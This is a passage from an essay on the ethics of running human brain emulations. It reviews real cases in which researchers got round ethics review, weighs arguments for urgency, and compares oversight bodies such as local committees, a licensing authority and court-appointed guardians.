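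Staged approval seems the best of the three, mainly because a committee can refuse a human emulation today and still get evidence that might change its mind. Metzinger would also refuse the human emulation today, so the practical disagreement is about animals. A committee that chose staging should approve an emulated mouse only if the laboratory would treat it at least as well as a living one, and if the results could show how to avoid hurting later emulations.

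## How could approval be forced through?

A committee that chose staged approval would refuse the example protocol today, but a determined laboratory could still run it. Researchers, companies and governments have got round ethics review many times in experiments on living people, and most of their methods would work at least as well for experiments on emulations.

Under current law, a private laboratory could skip the committee. It would need these methods only where a university, a funder or some future law required a committee's approval. The cases below are real, but none involved an emulation, so any account of how the same methods would work on the example protocol is a projection.

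### Calling it somebody else's research

In January 2012 Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds for a week, without asking whether they wanted to take part in an experiment. To test whether moods spread online, it hid a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users and a share of those containing negative words from others. The effect was tiny, with users who saw fewer positive posts writing about one fewer positive word in every thousand.

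One of the three authors worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University at the time of the study. Cornell's review board decided that it didn't need to review the study. In a statement reprinted in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Cornell professor Jeffrey Hancock had seen only the results, not the data. But the published paper credits all three authors with designing the research. Both accounts can be true if the design work happened in what Cornell called "initial discussions". In that case, two university scientists helped design an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people without a university board reviewing it.

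Verma, the journal's editor, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. But Verma worried that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The researchers had counted each user's acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

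A company could handle the example protocol in the same way without anyone breaking a rule, even if Congress extended the Common Rule to copies. It would start the copies on its own computers and call the work internal testing. A university neuroscientist would help design the memory tests and receive only the scores, so her board could conclude that she wasn't doing research on the copies herself. The donor's agreement to "computer modelling" would serve the same purpose as Facebook's data policy.

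### Calling the experiment a treatment

Between 2011 and 2013 the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini gave three patients at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm synthetic windpipes coated with bone marrow cells. A man referred from Iceland died 30 months after his transplant, following severe complications from the implant. An American man died of an unknown cause after four months. A young Turkish woman, who had two of the transplants, needed constant hospital care for years.

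The hospital maintained that the transplants were compassionate use, meaning treatment on humanitarian grounds for very ill people who had run out of options, and so needed no ethics approval. Region Stockholm's inquiry report, *The Macchiarini case* (2016), found instead that they looked like clinical research and should have gone to an ethics board, which would very probably have refused them. All three patients were seriously ill, but none had been in immediate danger of dying before surgery. Nobody had tested the particular combination of material, cells and growth drugs in whole animals.

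Karolinska Institutet, the medical university that employed Macchiarini jointly with the hospital, also ran an inquiry. Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg (2016), in *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case*, found that the university had pushed through his recruitment despite remarkably negative references. It had also listed the transplants among its research successes when it accounted for its research money, although they had been treated as care when somebody asked about permits.

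Swedish experts later found false information about ethical approval in the surgeon Macchiarini's papers, according to The Scientist's *Swedish ethics review board Macchiarini is guilty*. The Svea Court of Appeal (2023) sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for three gross assaults. The judges convicted him because he had realised that his method might injure his patients and make them suffer, and had been indifferent to that risk, though they didn't doubt that he had hoped the method would work.

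A laboratory could similarly describe the first run of an emulation as an attempt to revive a patient. Cerullo already calls preservation followed by emulation a life-saving procedure, and a dead donor has no other treatment available. The example protocol would be unconvincing as treatment because it involves three copies, planned experiments and storage at the end. A more careful laboratory would start one copy, call it a patient, and publish whatever it learned. The Swedish inquiry's answer seems right for that case too, because a humanitarian motive doesn't make review less necessary.

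### Shopping for a board

American researchers don't always have to use their own institution's board. Independent boards review studies for a fee, and a laboratory can look for a lenient one.

In 2008 and 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested how easily a made-up study could win approval. They invented a medical device company, a researcher with a fake CV and medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They designed the device to resemble examples that the FDA classes as posing a significant risk, and sent the protocol to three real ethics boards. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that one board asked for minor changes, such as simpler wording in the consent form, and then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe",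 while a member of another board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The approving board accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, though it could have checked this in a public database. None of the three boards questioned the fake CV or licence. ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identified the approving board as Coast IRB, which admitted its mistake and promised to reform its reviews.

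Two of the three boards did their job well, and the investigators had picked boards whose paperwork looked light, so the one approval doesn't mean that a third of American boards would approve anything. But a laboratory that wants approval would choose boards in the same way, and it needs only one to agree. If every board had a 10% chance of approving the example protocol, and they decided independently, a laboratory that tried ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

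The investigators also invented a review board, whose office was a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol involving invasive surgery. HHS registered the fake board through an online form and accepted it as the board responsible for the fake company's research. At the time, three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month. Officials told Kutz that they didn't check whether the information was true, and that more checking wouldn't be worthwhile even with more staff. The registration rules became stricter later in 2009, but more careful checking seems unlikely after Klote's dismissal in 2025 and the reported plans to loosen the Common Rule.

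A large institution can also set up its own ethics committee that will readily approve its studies. French law requires an independent regional committee to approve most studies that go beyond ordinary care, but the IHU-Méditerranée Infection, a Marseille research institute known for promoting hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19, often relied on a committee of its own. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance* (Frank, Bik and colleagues, 2026) quotes government inspectors who found that the committee's six members were either close to the institute or had a direct interest in its research. The form the committee used didn't include the study's protocol.

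An emulation company could easily build a committee inclined to approve its experiments. The committee would need people who understand neuron models, and most of them work in the field, know each other, and hope that emulation succeeds. Even if they are honest, they could be the wrong people to decide alone whether a copy is suffering.

### Pressure on the people who have to agree

In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed to have cloned human embryos and made stem cells from them. The results were fabricated. His papers reported using 427 eggs from volunteers, but investigators found that his team had collected over 2,000 from 119 women, many of whom had received money or cheaper fertility treatment. *Hwang Woo-suk's Use of Human Eggs for Research 2002-2005* (Clay) recounts that South Korea's National Bioethics Committee concluded Hwang had coerced two of his own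 researchers into donating. He had also persuaded eight more to sign forms promising eggs if he needed them.

Hwang insisted that his researchers had donated eggs freely and without his knowledge. But the committee found that a junior researcher had been made to sign her consent in front of him, according to AsiaNews' *The Hwang case, researcher did not give eggs freely*. His university's investigators found that he had gone to the hospital with a student donor, as extracts in Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication* show. In 2009, a court convicted him of embezzlement and breaking bioethics law.

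Every woman's signature on those forms was genuine, so a committee that only checks signatures would miss this kind of pressure. A brain emulation company might ask its staff to register as donors to show faith in the product. A 30-year-old engineer would probably sign, since she wants to keep her job and doesn't expect to die soon. If she later became terminally ill, her employer would have her form on file and a strong interest in her brain. Rules that bar staff from donating, like those Feygin and colleagues propose, would deal with most of this. But they wouldn't protect a junior technician who notices that a copy seems frightened and has to tell the boss to stop the experiment.

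Committee members can come under pressure too. Two local boards reviewed Hwang's work, and Han (2007), in *The Ethical and Regulatory Problems in the Stem Cell Scandal*, concludes that both deferred to his heavy-handed influence. He was a national hero at the time, and his team had close ties with government officials, which probably made it harder for board members to disagree with him.

There is less evidence about how often ordinary members feel pressured. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 574 board members at American academic medical centres for a study published in 2006. More than a third reported a relationship with industry in the previous year, and about 15% said their board had considered a protocol from a company they had a relationship with, or from its competitor. These figures measure conflicts of interest rather than pressure, and most respondents said they had never thought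 a colleague's ties had improperly affected a decision.

Often the pressure is just lack of time. GAO's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* warned in 1996 that shortages of time and resources were making boards less effective, and some boards at the time spent only a minute or two on each review. A board with 30 routine studies on its agenda might well read "three runs of a computational model, 30 days" and approve the study without discussing it.

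### Forging the approval

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whose embryos he had altered in the hope of making them immune to HIV. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), prosecutors showed that his team had fabricated an ethical review certificate and recruited eight couples. Two of the women gave birth to three babies. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000.

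The court found that He Jiankui had other people forge the ethics documents, China Daily reports. Provincial investigators also accused him of forging blood tests, raising his own funds and deliberately evading supervision, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. Although he pleaded guilty, outsiders know the evidence mostly through official summaries, because the court heard the case in private and Xinhua is a state news agency.

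For the example protocol, a forger could alter a genuine approval. The laboratory might already have one for mapping the wiring of a donated brain, and could add a line about "functional testing" before sending it to the brain bank or to the company that rents out the computers. Few of the people who receive such a document would ring the committee to check it. Running three copies on a forged approval would also be easier to hide than He Jiankui's experiment, because it would produce large computer files rather than children.

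### State secrecy

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the American atomic weapons programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of it, so they could set safety limits for weapons workers. Most of the patients never learned what was in the injection. The government sponsored several thousand radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, although many used harmless traces of radioactive material to study how the body works.

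President Clinton appointed an advisory committee to investigate, and it reported in 1995. One of its most important findings was that officials had often hidden experiments to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, rather than to keep information from an enemy. In 1947, for example, an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to withhold documents about human experiments if releasing them might upset public opinion or lead to legal action.

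The government had a good reason to study plutonium, since thousands of workers were handling it. But because the research was secret, officials could choose a bad way of doing it without anyone outside objecting.

An intelligence agency that wanted to question a copy of a dead officer could call the run an operation, classify the scan, and restrict any ethical review to people with security clearance, all of whom might work for the agency. It could also keep the copies' running speed secret, so that outsiders who heard about a "30-day test" wouldn't know whether it had lasted 300 subjective days or 3,000. This is speculation, since no agency can do this yet. But states have done similar things with patients in ordinary hospitals, even though those patients had names, doctors and relatives.

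### One harmless step at a time

A laboratory can also win approval honestly, or almost honestly, by never asking for the whole experiment at once. It could divide the example protocol like this:

| Step | How the laboratory could describe it | What the description leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the brain | Tissue donation | The laboratory means to run it |
| Scanning | Imaging of banked tissue | The file may contain everything needed to produce a mind |
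| Mapping the wiring | Data analysis | The next step is to switch it on |
| 12 test runs | Finding faults in software | A faulty version might be in pain |
| Starting three copies | Repeat runs of a tested model | These would be the first complete ones |
| 30 days of experiments | A simulated drug trial | Somebody may have the simulated disease |
| Archiving | Data storage | Nobody has promised to restart the copies |

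Each description is true as far as it goes. A reviewer who saw only one row might approve it in ten minutes.

By April 2026, 258 of the Marseille institute's publications had cited a single ethics approval, number 09-022. Frank and colleagues obtained the approval documents behind 374 of the institute's papers and judged that at least 304 described procedures, such as taking samples, that the documents didn't cover. One approved study can properly lead to several papers, and a small number of the cases they investigated were honest mistakes. But editors had already retracted 64 of the institute's papers and published warnings about 270 more.

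Staged approval, which seemed the best policy for emulation, also proceeds in small steps, so it could become a way to force approval through if the committee isn't careful. Under proper staging, the committee sees the whole plan at the start, reviews the results of each stage before approving the next, and can stop if they are bad. At Karolinska, surgeons went on to the second and third patients without gathering enough information about how the first was doing, or without paying enough attention to the information they had.

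The best time for the laboratory to ask for further permission would be after the scan was finished. Asimov Press estimates that mapping a mouse brain with the latest methods would cost about $100 million. A human brain has roughly 1,200 times as many neurons, so at the same price per neuron it would cost over $120 billion. Methods will surely become cheaper before anybody tries, but even a hundredth of that would be $1.2 billion. The laboratory would then tell the committee that the donor is dead, the brain has been sliced, the money has been spent, and it would be absurd to stop now.

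The financial part of that argument is sound. Suppose the scan cost $1.2 billion, running the copies would cost $10 million, and the results would be worth $300 million. The whole project is a bad investment before the scan, but once the scan has been paid for, the run is a good one. None of this affects the risk to the copies. If it would have been wrong to put them through 300 subjective days of experiments before the scan existed, it is still wrong afterwards, and the committee should be able to refuse the run however much the scan cost.

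### Why an emulation is easier to exploit than a patient

Most of these cases became public because somebody talked about them. Four doctors reported Macchiarini to his university, and Swedish television later broadcast a series about him. A young scientist in Hwang's laboratory said in an interview that she had donated eggs. In 1993 a newspaper reporter in New Mexico published the names of several people injected with plutonium, and their relatives spoke to her. He Jiankui and the Facebook researchers announced their own work and apparently did not expect the reaction.

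A copy could talk only to the people the laboratory allowed it to meet. If it complained, the staff could restore it to an earlier state, and it wouldn't remember the complaint. It couldn't vote for a politician who promised to protect it, and it would have no seat on the committee. Its family would be the donor's family, who might not know it existed. Even if they knew, any rights they had would probably concern the donor's tissue or their own privacy. If the staff deleted the copy, there would be no body for a coroner to examine, and the only record might be an entry in a log.

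The makers could have a lot to gain. Some would gain money, and a start-up like Eon Systems, which has publicly announced its targets, may struggle to find investors if it misses them. Others would gain prestige. The Stockholm inquiry describes how people used words like "star surgeon" and "internationally leading" when Macchiarini was appointed, and the first person to emulate a human would be far more famous than he was. A government might think it had to emulate a human before a rival did.

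These motives don't show that anyone at Eon or elsewhere would mistreat a copy. Makers also have reasons to treat copies well, since a terrified copy would produce poor data and the staff might come to like it. But the research subjects in the earlier cases had most of the protections a copy lacks, and those protections often failed.

### The argument that there is no time

Some people want to speed up emulation because they think that would make the world safer. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would broadly be safer if it came sooner. If engineers learn to emulate brains while computers are barely powerful enough, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and society will have time to adjust. If the scans come much later, when computing is cheap, somebody might start a million fast copies in the first week. They also think,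 less confidently, that scanning brains before scientists fully understand them may be safer, because there would then be more emulations at the start.

The argument about computers is good, but it is weaker now because computers have become much faster since 2014 and some of the advantage of being early has gone. A supporter could reply that this is a reason to hurry, before the rest is lost.

Another hope is that emulation could reduce the danger from artificial intelligence. Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, argued that a world with emulations wouldn't stay stable for long but might help people build safe AI (Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*). People might copy trusted researchers and run the copies quickly to work on the problem. The copies would already have human values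 instead of having to be taught them.

Some opponents are just as worried about AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that emulation research could show people building dangerous AI how the brain's algorithms work. It allows that a race to emulate a brain might be worth trying if somebody had already discovered those algorithms. But in a discussion described in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation wouldn't necessarily help AI research very much, since engineers might copy a brain without learning its algorithms.

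Timing is the bigger problem for this hope. Saad (2025) points out that AI companies are making impressive progress, while detailed human brain emulation may not be feasible for decades. The Asimov Press essay's author first became interested in emulation as a way to make AI share our values, but is now less certain of this because AI has moved so fast. If powerful AI arrives in 10 years and emulation in 30, emulation can't help make the first powerful AI safe.

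Still, a committee shouldn't dismiss the argument just because it is speculative. If running the three copies reduced by one in a million the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people, it would save 8,000 lives on average. That far outweighs what the copies could lose in their combined two and a half years of experience.

Nobody knows whether the experiment would reduce the danger by one in a million, leave it unchanged, or slightly increase it. The estimate would mostly come from people who wanted to run the experiment. Even a correct estimate would be a reason to fund scanning, mouse emulations and better tests for distress, not to use a forged certificate or a copy that has asked to stop. If the first human emulation is 30 years away, a six-month ethics review would add less than 2% to the wait.

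A laboratory with a strong argument for urgency should be able to persuade volunteers with it. It could explain the danger to donors while they are alive, then start one copy and explain it again to the copy. If copies keep refusing, the argument may be weaker than the laboratory thinks, or the copies may have understood something about being a copy that the staff haven't.

### A fast review that kept the rules

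Researchers had a much better reason to hurry during the COVID-19 pandemic than any emulation laboratory has today. In October 2020 the British government announced funding for a challenge trial, in which doctors would deliberately infect healthy people with the virus to learn quickly how infection begins and, later, to compare vaccines. Doctors had no reliable cure for anyone who became seriously ill.

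The Health Research Authority, which oversees ethics committees for the National Health Service, set up a special committee for the review. It approved the study in February 2021, about four months after the announcement, and the first volunteers received the virus in March. Doctors gave it to 36 people aged 18 to 30. About half became infected, and none of the 36 had a serious adverse event.

The study could move quickly and still use willing participants, because tens of thousands of people around the world had already offered to take part in such trials. The researchers picked young, healthy adults to keep the risk low, told them what they were agreeing to, and monitored them around the clock. The special committee saved time because its members could review the study at once instead of leaving it in a queue.

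Some ethicists doubted that the trial was still worth doing, since Britain had begun vaccinating people in December 2020. The researchers learned useful things about how infection develops, but one of the most urgent reasons for the trial had weakened before it began. An emulation committee should expect its own reasons to weaken in the same way, and ask again at each stage whether the emergency that justified the hurry still exists.

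The comparison is also limited because British doctors had given volunteers colds and flu for decades, so the committee had a lot of experience to draw on. No such experience exists for waking a human emulation. A committee could meet and read the example protocol quickly, but it would still have to wait for the emulated mouse.

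## Who should have the power to authorise it?

The COVID-19 trial went to a special committee that could meet quickly and had the relevant expertise. An emulation study would need more, because a copy can't leave the study or alert the press. Four questions can help choose the body that authorises it. Does it know enough to judge the protocol? Is it independent of the people who would gain from approval? Does anyone speak for the emulation? Can it stop a study already under way, soon enough to help someone living at ten times normal speed?

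No existing body meets all four criteria. A public licensing authority would come closest, provided someone else represented the emulation.

### How scientists have overseen brain organoids

Brain organoids are the nearest precedent, because they are also models of the human brain that might one day feel something. In a study published in April 2021 and covered in Heidt's *New report dissects ethics of emerging human brain cell models*, a US National Academies panel thought existing committees could cope for now. Lavazza and Chinaia (2023) report in *Human brain organoids and their ethical issues* that the International Society for Stem Cell Research exempted brain organoids from any specific ethical oversight.

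The society's earlier guidelines recommended specialised review for human embryos and for embryo-like structures that might develop into a human organism. Brain organoids can't do that, so they would have escaped this review even if they became conscious, as Koplin and Savulescu (2019) pointed out in *Moral limits of brain organoid research*.

Most organoid researchers seem comfortable with light oversight. Lavazza and Chinaia interviewed 21 of them and found that nearly all saw no need to discuss giving organoids moral status or protection. One said organoids "look like something you take out of your nose". Some worried about cell donors' consent and exaggerated news coverage.

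On 18 October 2022, a group of ethicists and scientists wrote that organoids had no systematic sensory input or output, and that public worries about consciousness would remain unfounded for the foreseeable future. They may well be right about organoids. But on 12 October, one team had reported that human organoids transplanted into rats responded to the rats' sensory input and could drive their reward-seeking behaviour, and another had reported that neurons in a dish had learned to play a version of the video game Pong. Neither result shows that the tissue felt anything, but both show that reassuring descriptions of this kind can quickly become outdated.

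In November 2025 Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist who makes organoids, and Greely brought 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers to Asilomar in California, where geneticists had agreed on safety rules for their own field 50 years earlier. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) lists the problems they saw in current oversight. University boards review one protocol at a time and never see the whole field. Professional societies update their guidelines too slowly, national academies study the subject only when someone pays them to, and no international body monitors the research. KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) reports that scientists and patient advocates at the meeting often stressed speed, while bioethicists were more likely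 to talk about guardrails.

Britain has gone a little further. In May 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, published *Neural organoids* (2026). Its first recommendation is that the government explore statutory regulation of emerging biotechnologies. The HRA (2026), the health research regulator that set up the COVID-19 committee, welcomed the report but noted that organoid research "comes within our remit if it involves people or their tissue". In October the Council announced an alliance of regulators, funders and tissue banks to write guidance on consent, animal welfare and what "sentience" should mean for organoids (*New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, 2026). The alliance will consider organoids combined with computers, but a fully digital brain contains no organoid, so the guidance may not cover one.

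It has therefore taken more than five years to get from "no new rules" to a group that will write some guidance, and the guidance won't give anybody the power to stop an experiment. That may be tolerable for organoids, because Greely told Undark that they aren't brains, mainly because they don't have the right architecture (*As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, 2026). But an emulation is supposed to have that architecture, so the best reason for regulating organoids slowly doesn't apply to it.

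### Local committees, and whether they work

Local ethics committees already exist and know how to review consent forms. One would probably have noticed that "computer modelling" doesn't describe making three copies of the donor. But a local committee may have no member who can judge a neuron model, its own university may want the prestige of the study, and if it meets only once a month, it can't stop a 30-day study. Montojo (2026), in *From Principles to Practice*, asks when an organoid study needs expertise beyond a committee's usual scope. A study of a human emulation would always need such expertise.

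It is also hard to say whether ethics committees protect anyone. Chomanski cites one legal scholar who thinks American boards have a poor record, and three reviews that found no workable way to measure how well boards do their job. *Beyond Research Ethics* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2019) discusses the critic Robert Klitzman, who doubts that the paperwork makes research subjects safer. Time and money spent on review can't go to science that might help patients, so the burden of review is an ethical problem too.

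This doesn't show that committees fail. Their biggest successes are the harmful studies they prevent, and nobody can count the injuries those studies would have caused. Accident figures also don't show when a committee improved a study before it started. Measuring how much good review does would require comparing similar studies with and without it, which would expose some volunteers to unreviewed research. So it is reasonable to keep ethics committees for living people, where they at least have decades of experience, and still doubt that extending them to emulations would be enough.

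Stahl and colleagues propose adding continuous discussion between a project's ethicists and scientists to formal review. They describe how this worked in the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme, but they were responsible for the ethics work there, so their account isn't independent. In *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova (2024) want something similar, which they call embedded ethics, for their own work on computers made from organoids. An ethicist who sits with the engineers might hear about an extra test run before any committee did. But it will be hard for that ethicist to shut down a project they work on every day, so they should report to whoever decides rather than make the decision themselves.

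### A specialised national committee

A national committee could bring together people whom no single university employs, such as computational neuroscientists, anaesthetists, and nurses who care for patients who can't communicate. Scientists working on organoid computers have proposed something like this in Nature, with independent committees just for their field, according to Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate*. They would prefer researchers to start new cell lines from donors who agree to biocomputing, or else ask earlier donors for fresh consent. The committee would consider letting researchers use the old cells only if neither is possible.

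A single committee would also stop laboratories from applying to one board after another until one approves. The laboratory in the earlier illustration had a 65% chance of approval with ten boards to try, and would have a 10% chance with one national committee.

A committee's opinion is binding only if a law or a funder makes it so. Otherwise, a private company could ignore it and start the copies anyway. The committee would also struggle to find experts with no stake in the answer, but it could call interested experts as witnesses and leave the vote to others.

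### A licensing authority

Britain faced a similar problem with human embryos after the first "test-tube baby" was born in 1978. Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which began work in 1991. A laboratory that wants to do research on a human embryo needs a licence from the Authority for that project, and working without one is a crime. The Authority inspects laboratories and can suspend or revoke a licence. Its chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from those professions must be a minority of its members.

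An emulation authority could work much the same way. It would employ its own engineers, inspect the computers on site, and license the laboratory and each study. The licence could fix the number of test runs, the maximum speed and the total subjective days. Unlike a local committee, the authority would have power over a company that takes no public money. It could also require a remote switch that lets its duty officer pause every copy within seconds.

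The law on embryos also illustrates the danger of setting a limit that is hard to justify. It forbids keeping an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of the primitive streak, a groove that marks roughly the last point at which an embryo can split into twins. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that this limit is hard to defend on any theory of moral status, because it is too long if embryos matter from conception and much too short if only conscious beings matter. They would replace it with limits based on what the embryo can do, backed by careful monitoring.

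They have a point about the philosophy, but inspectors can't test for consciousness, so a time limit is easier to enforce. For emulations, the law should probably set a few crude limits that anyone can verify, such as running only one copy at normal speed, and let the authority add more precise ones as it learns more.

For emulated animals, the authority could borrow the limits that Koplin and Savulescu propose for possibly conscious organoids. Researchers would have to show that the purpose outweighs the likely harm and that they couldn't achieve it with something unconscious. They would use as few subjects as possible, choose those with the least capacity to suffer, and design the study to reduce suffering. They could inflict severe long-term suffering only for a critically important purpose. Koplin and Savulescu accept this exception because they doubt that an organoid could be a person.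 A faithful copy of an adult human probably would be one, so the authority shouldn't extend the exception to emulated humans.

The main weakness of licensing is that the regulator may not be independent, because governments often want the research they regulate. Undark reports that in 2025 the FDA said it would promote organoids as an alternative to animal testing, and the National Institutes of Health committed $87 million to a centre for standardising organoid research. Neither decision is sinister, but an agency that had just spent that much on emulation would find it awkward to forbid the first emulation. The department that funds the science therefore shouldn't have the power to authorise it.

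### A guardian for somebody who doesn't exist yet

Everyone on a licensing panel has to weigh the copy's interests against everyone else's. Somebody else should argue only for the copy.

An ethics committee's approval doesn't replace consent. An American board decides whether researchers may ask a child's parents for permission, and the parents can still refuse. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay about "mindclones", digital versions of particular people, mistakenly argues that a committee can itself consent on behalf of someone who can't. It concludes that the committee's approval "solves the problem of ethical consent" for the birth of a mindclone. But if the committee also gave the permission, nobody else could refuse on that person's behalf.

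American rules already require a separate advocate in one situation that resembles the copy's. Before researchers enrol children in state care in some of the riskier kinds of study, the board must appoint each child an advocate who has no connection with the researchers or the organisation looking after the child. Courts also appoint people to represent those who don't exist yet, for example when a change to a family trust might affect unborn grandchildren. But representing someone's share of a trust is much easier than guessing whether they would want to exist.

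A court could appoint a guardian for the emulation as soon as a laboratory applies for a licence. The guardian shouldn't be the donor's widow or widower, who may be desperate to have the donor back or may have inherited the donor's property. Before the run, the guardian would read the protocol, question the engineers, and argue against any part that seemed bad for the emulation. Once the emulation was running, the guardian would meet it in private, explain its rights, and be able to pause the run without anyone's permission. Once the emulation could decide for itself, the guardian should become its lawyer and follow its instructions.

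The three copies would need three guardians, since a treatment that is good for A may depend on leaving B ill. The guardians would also need more time than guardians usually have. Because the copies would run at ten times normal speed, a guardian who spent eight hours a day reviewing recordings at normal speed would see only a thirtieth of a copy's life, compared with a third if the copy ran at normal speed.

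A court would be highly independent but poorly equipped to judge whether a model has the right number of ion channels. It would also have to wait for someone to bring a case. Judges are therefore better suited to appointing guardians and hearing disputes than to issuing the first approval.

### Developers and international bodies

The people building emulations know more about them than anyone else. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* asks developers to consider personal identity, moral status, fair access and oversight before the technology matures. The foundation develops the framework with a journal club on consciousness and invites public comments. Its ethics department also runs panels and other events. This work is useful. The foundation also quickly disputed Eon's claim to have uploaded a fly, which shows that people in the field can criticise each other.

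But the foundation also says it leads research and development towards whole brain emulation, and it has no legal power over a company like Eon. A company that adopted the framework voluntarily could stop a bad run faster than any outsider, but it could also drop the framework if following it became expensive. Developers should write the technical standards, and somebody else should decide whether a laboratory has met them.

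An international body would have the opposite problem. It could be fairly independent of any one laboratory, but it couldn't switch off a computer unless national governments gave it that power. The Asilomar participants wanted oversight of organoids to be international but decentralised, so that different regions could follow their own values. But an emulation's scan can be moved to whichever region has the loosest values. An international body could still usefully keep a shared register of scans and circulate reports of what went wrong, so that laboratories in one country don't repeat painful mistakes already made in another.

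### Chomanski's market for protection

Chomanski thinks searching for the right public authority is a mistake. He treats each part of the earlier definition of vulnerability as a matter of degree. A person is less vulnerable if more suppliers can meet their need, if the need is weaker, or if rules limit a supplier's freedom to refuse. An emulation is close to the worst case on all three, since one laboratory can withhold its entire environment.

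He also uses the story of the genie and Balthasar to argue that nobody would need to check on Balthasar if everyone were perfectly just, and that inspectors wouldn't help if everyone were a sadist, because they would be sadists too. Our world is in between, and most people look after themselves first, including those who would run any institution that protects emulations.

Chomanski considers the usual candidates with this in mind. One is a licence to create emulations, similar to the licence to have children that some philosophers have proposed. He expects politics and special interests to distort both. Child protection services investigate abuse after it happens, but several studies have found that reporting and investigating it had no effect on children's wellbeing. Ethics boards have the uncertain record described above. Voters could in theory hold all these bodies to account, but most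 know little about policy and may not care much about emulations.

Chomanski would rather let emulations choose who protects them, an idea he sums up as "no protection without taxation". If they can do useful work, they can earn money and pay a security company to protect them. Companies would compete for their business, and each would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, since those are potential customers. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, and countries would then compete for their taxes by treating them well.

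The proposal is clever, and he is right that public inspectors can be selfish or ignorant. But it can't answer who should authorise the first run, because an emulation that isn't running can't hire anyone. The 12 test versions couldn't hire anyone either, and they may need protection most. Even a healthy copy might not be able to afford security. If its computer costs $1,000 a day, as in the earlier illustration, a salary of $100,000 a year would fall $265,000 short of the annual computer bill alone.

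Even a copy with money would need the laboratory's permission to contact a security company. If the laboratory refused, the company would have to go to court, so the market still depends on a public authority. Competition between countries could also fail, because laboratories can move long before their copies can. A government that wanted the investment might promise not to interfere with the laboratory.

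Chomanski says his proposals are only sketches. He doesn't think the market would work for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, so he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse. It could also tempt them to wait until the abuse was bad enough to make a lawsuit profitable, though he hopes liability insurers would push laboratories to prevent abuse.

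This seems the most valuable part of the paper, and there is no reason to limit it to animals. A charity or a relative of the donor could sue on behalf of a human copy if its guardian is lazy or corrupt. By Chomanski's definition, making a copy less vulnerable means ensuring that no single person can ignore it without consequences.

### How the candidates compare

| Body | Is it competent? | Is it independent? | Who speaks for the emulation? | Can it stop a run? |
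|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local ethics committee | On consent, but rarely on neuron models | Partly, since its institution may gain | Nobody in particular | Only where rules give it authority, and often too slowly |
| Specialised national committee | Yes, if it can find enough experts | Mostly | Nobody, unless it appoints someone | Only if a law or funder backs it |
| Licensing authority | Yes, with its own engineers | Yes, if its budget and appointments are protected | Nobody, unless the law requires it | Yes |
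| Court with a guardian | On rights, but not on the science | Yes | The guardian | Yes, once somebody brings a case |
| International body | Yes | Of laboratories, less so of governments | Possibly an appointed advocate | Not without national law |
| Developers | Yes | No | Whoever the developer chooses | Yes, if they want to |
| Competing protection companies | Perhaps | It depends on who pays them | The company, for a copy that can pay | Only with a court's help |

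The best arrangement is for the licensing authority to decide whether a study may start, with a court-appointed guardian able to challenge that decision and to pause the study at any time. A local committee could still check the donor's consent.

Adding a second decision-maker blocks more bad protocols, but also more good ones. Suppose a bad protocol has a 10% chance of getting past the authority and, independently, a 10% chance of surviving the guardian's challenge in court. Only 1% of bad protocols would then go ahead. If a good protocol has an 80% chance at each step, 64% of good ones would go ahead. That seems acceptable for a first human emulation, because a laboratory can improve a good protocol and apply again.

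It should also be much easier to stop a run than to start one. The guardian, the monitor and the authority's duty officer should each be able to pause the copies without anyone else's approval, but only the authority should be able to let the study resume.

### What to ask the public

Experts shouldn't settle all of this alone, because the public would have to live alongside emulations. Birch would let a panel of ordinary citizens decide which precautions are proportionate. But people's views about uploading depend partly on beliefs that scientists can't test.

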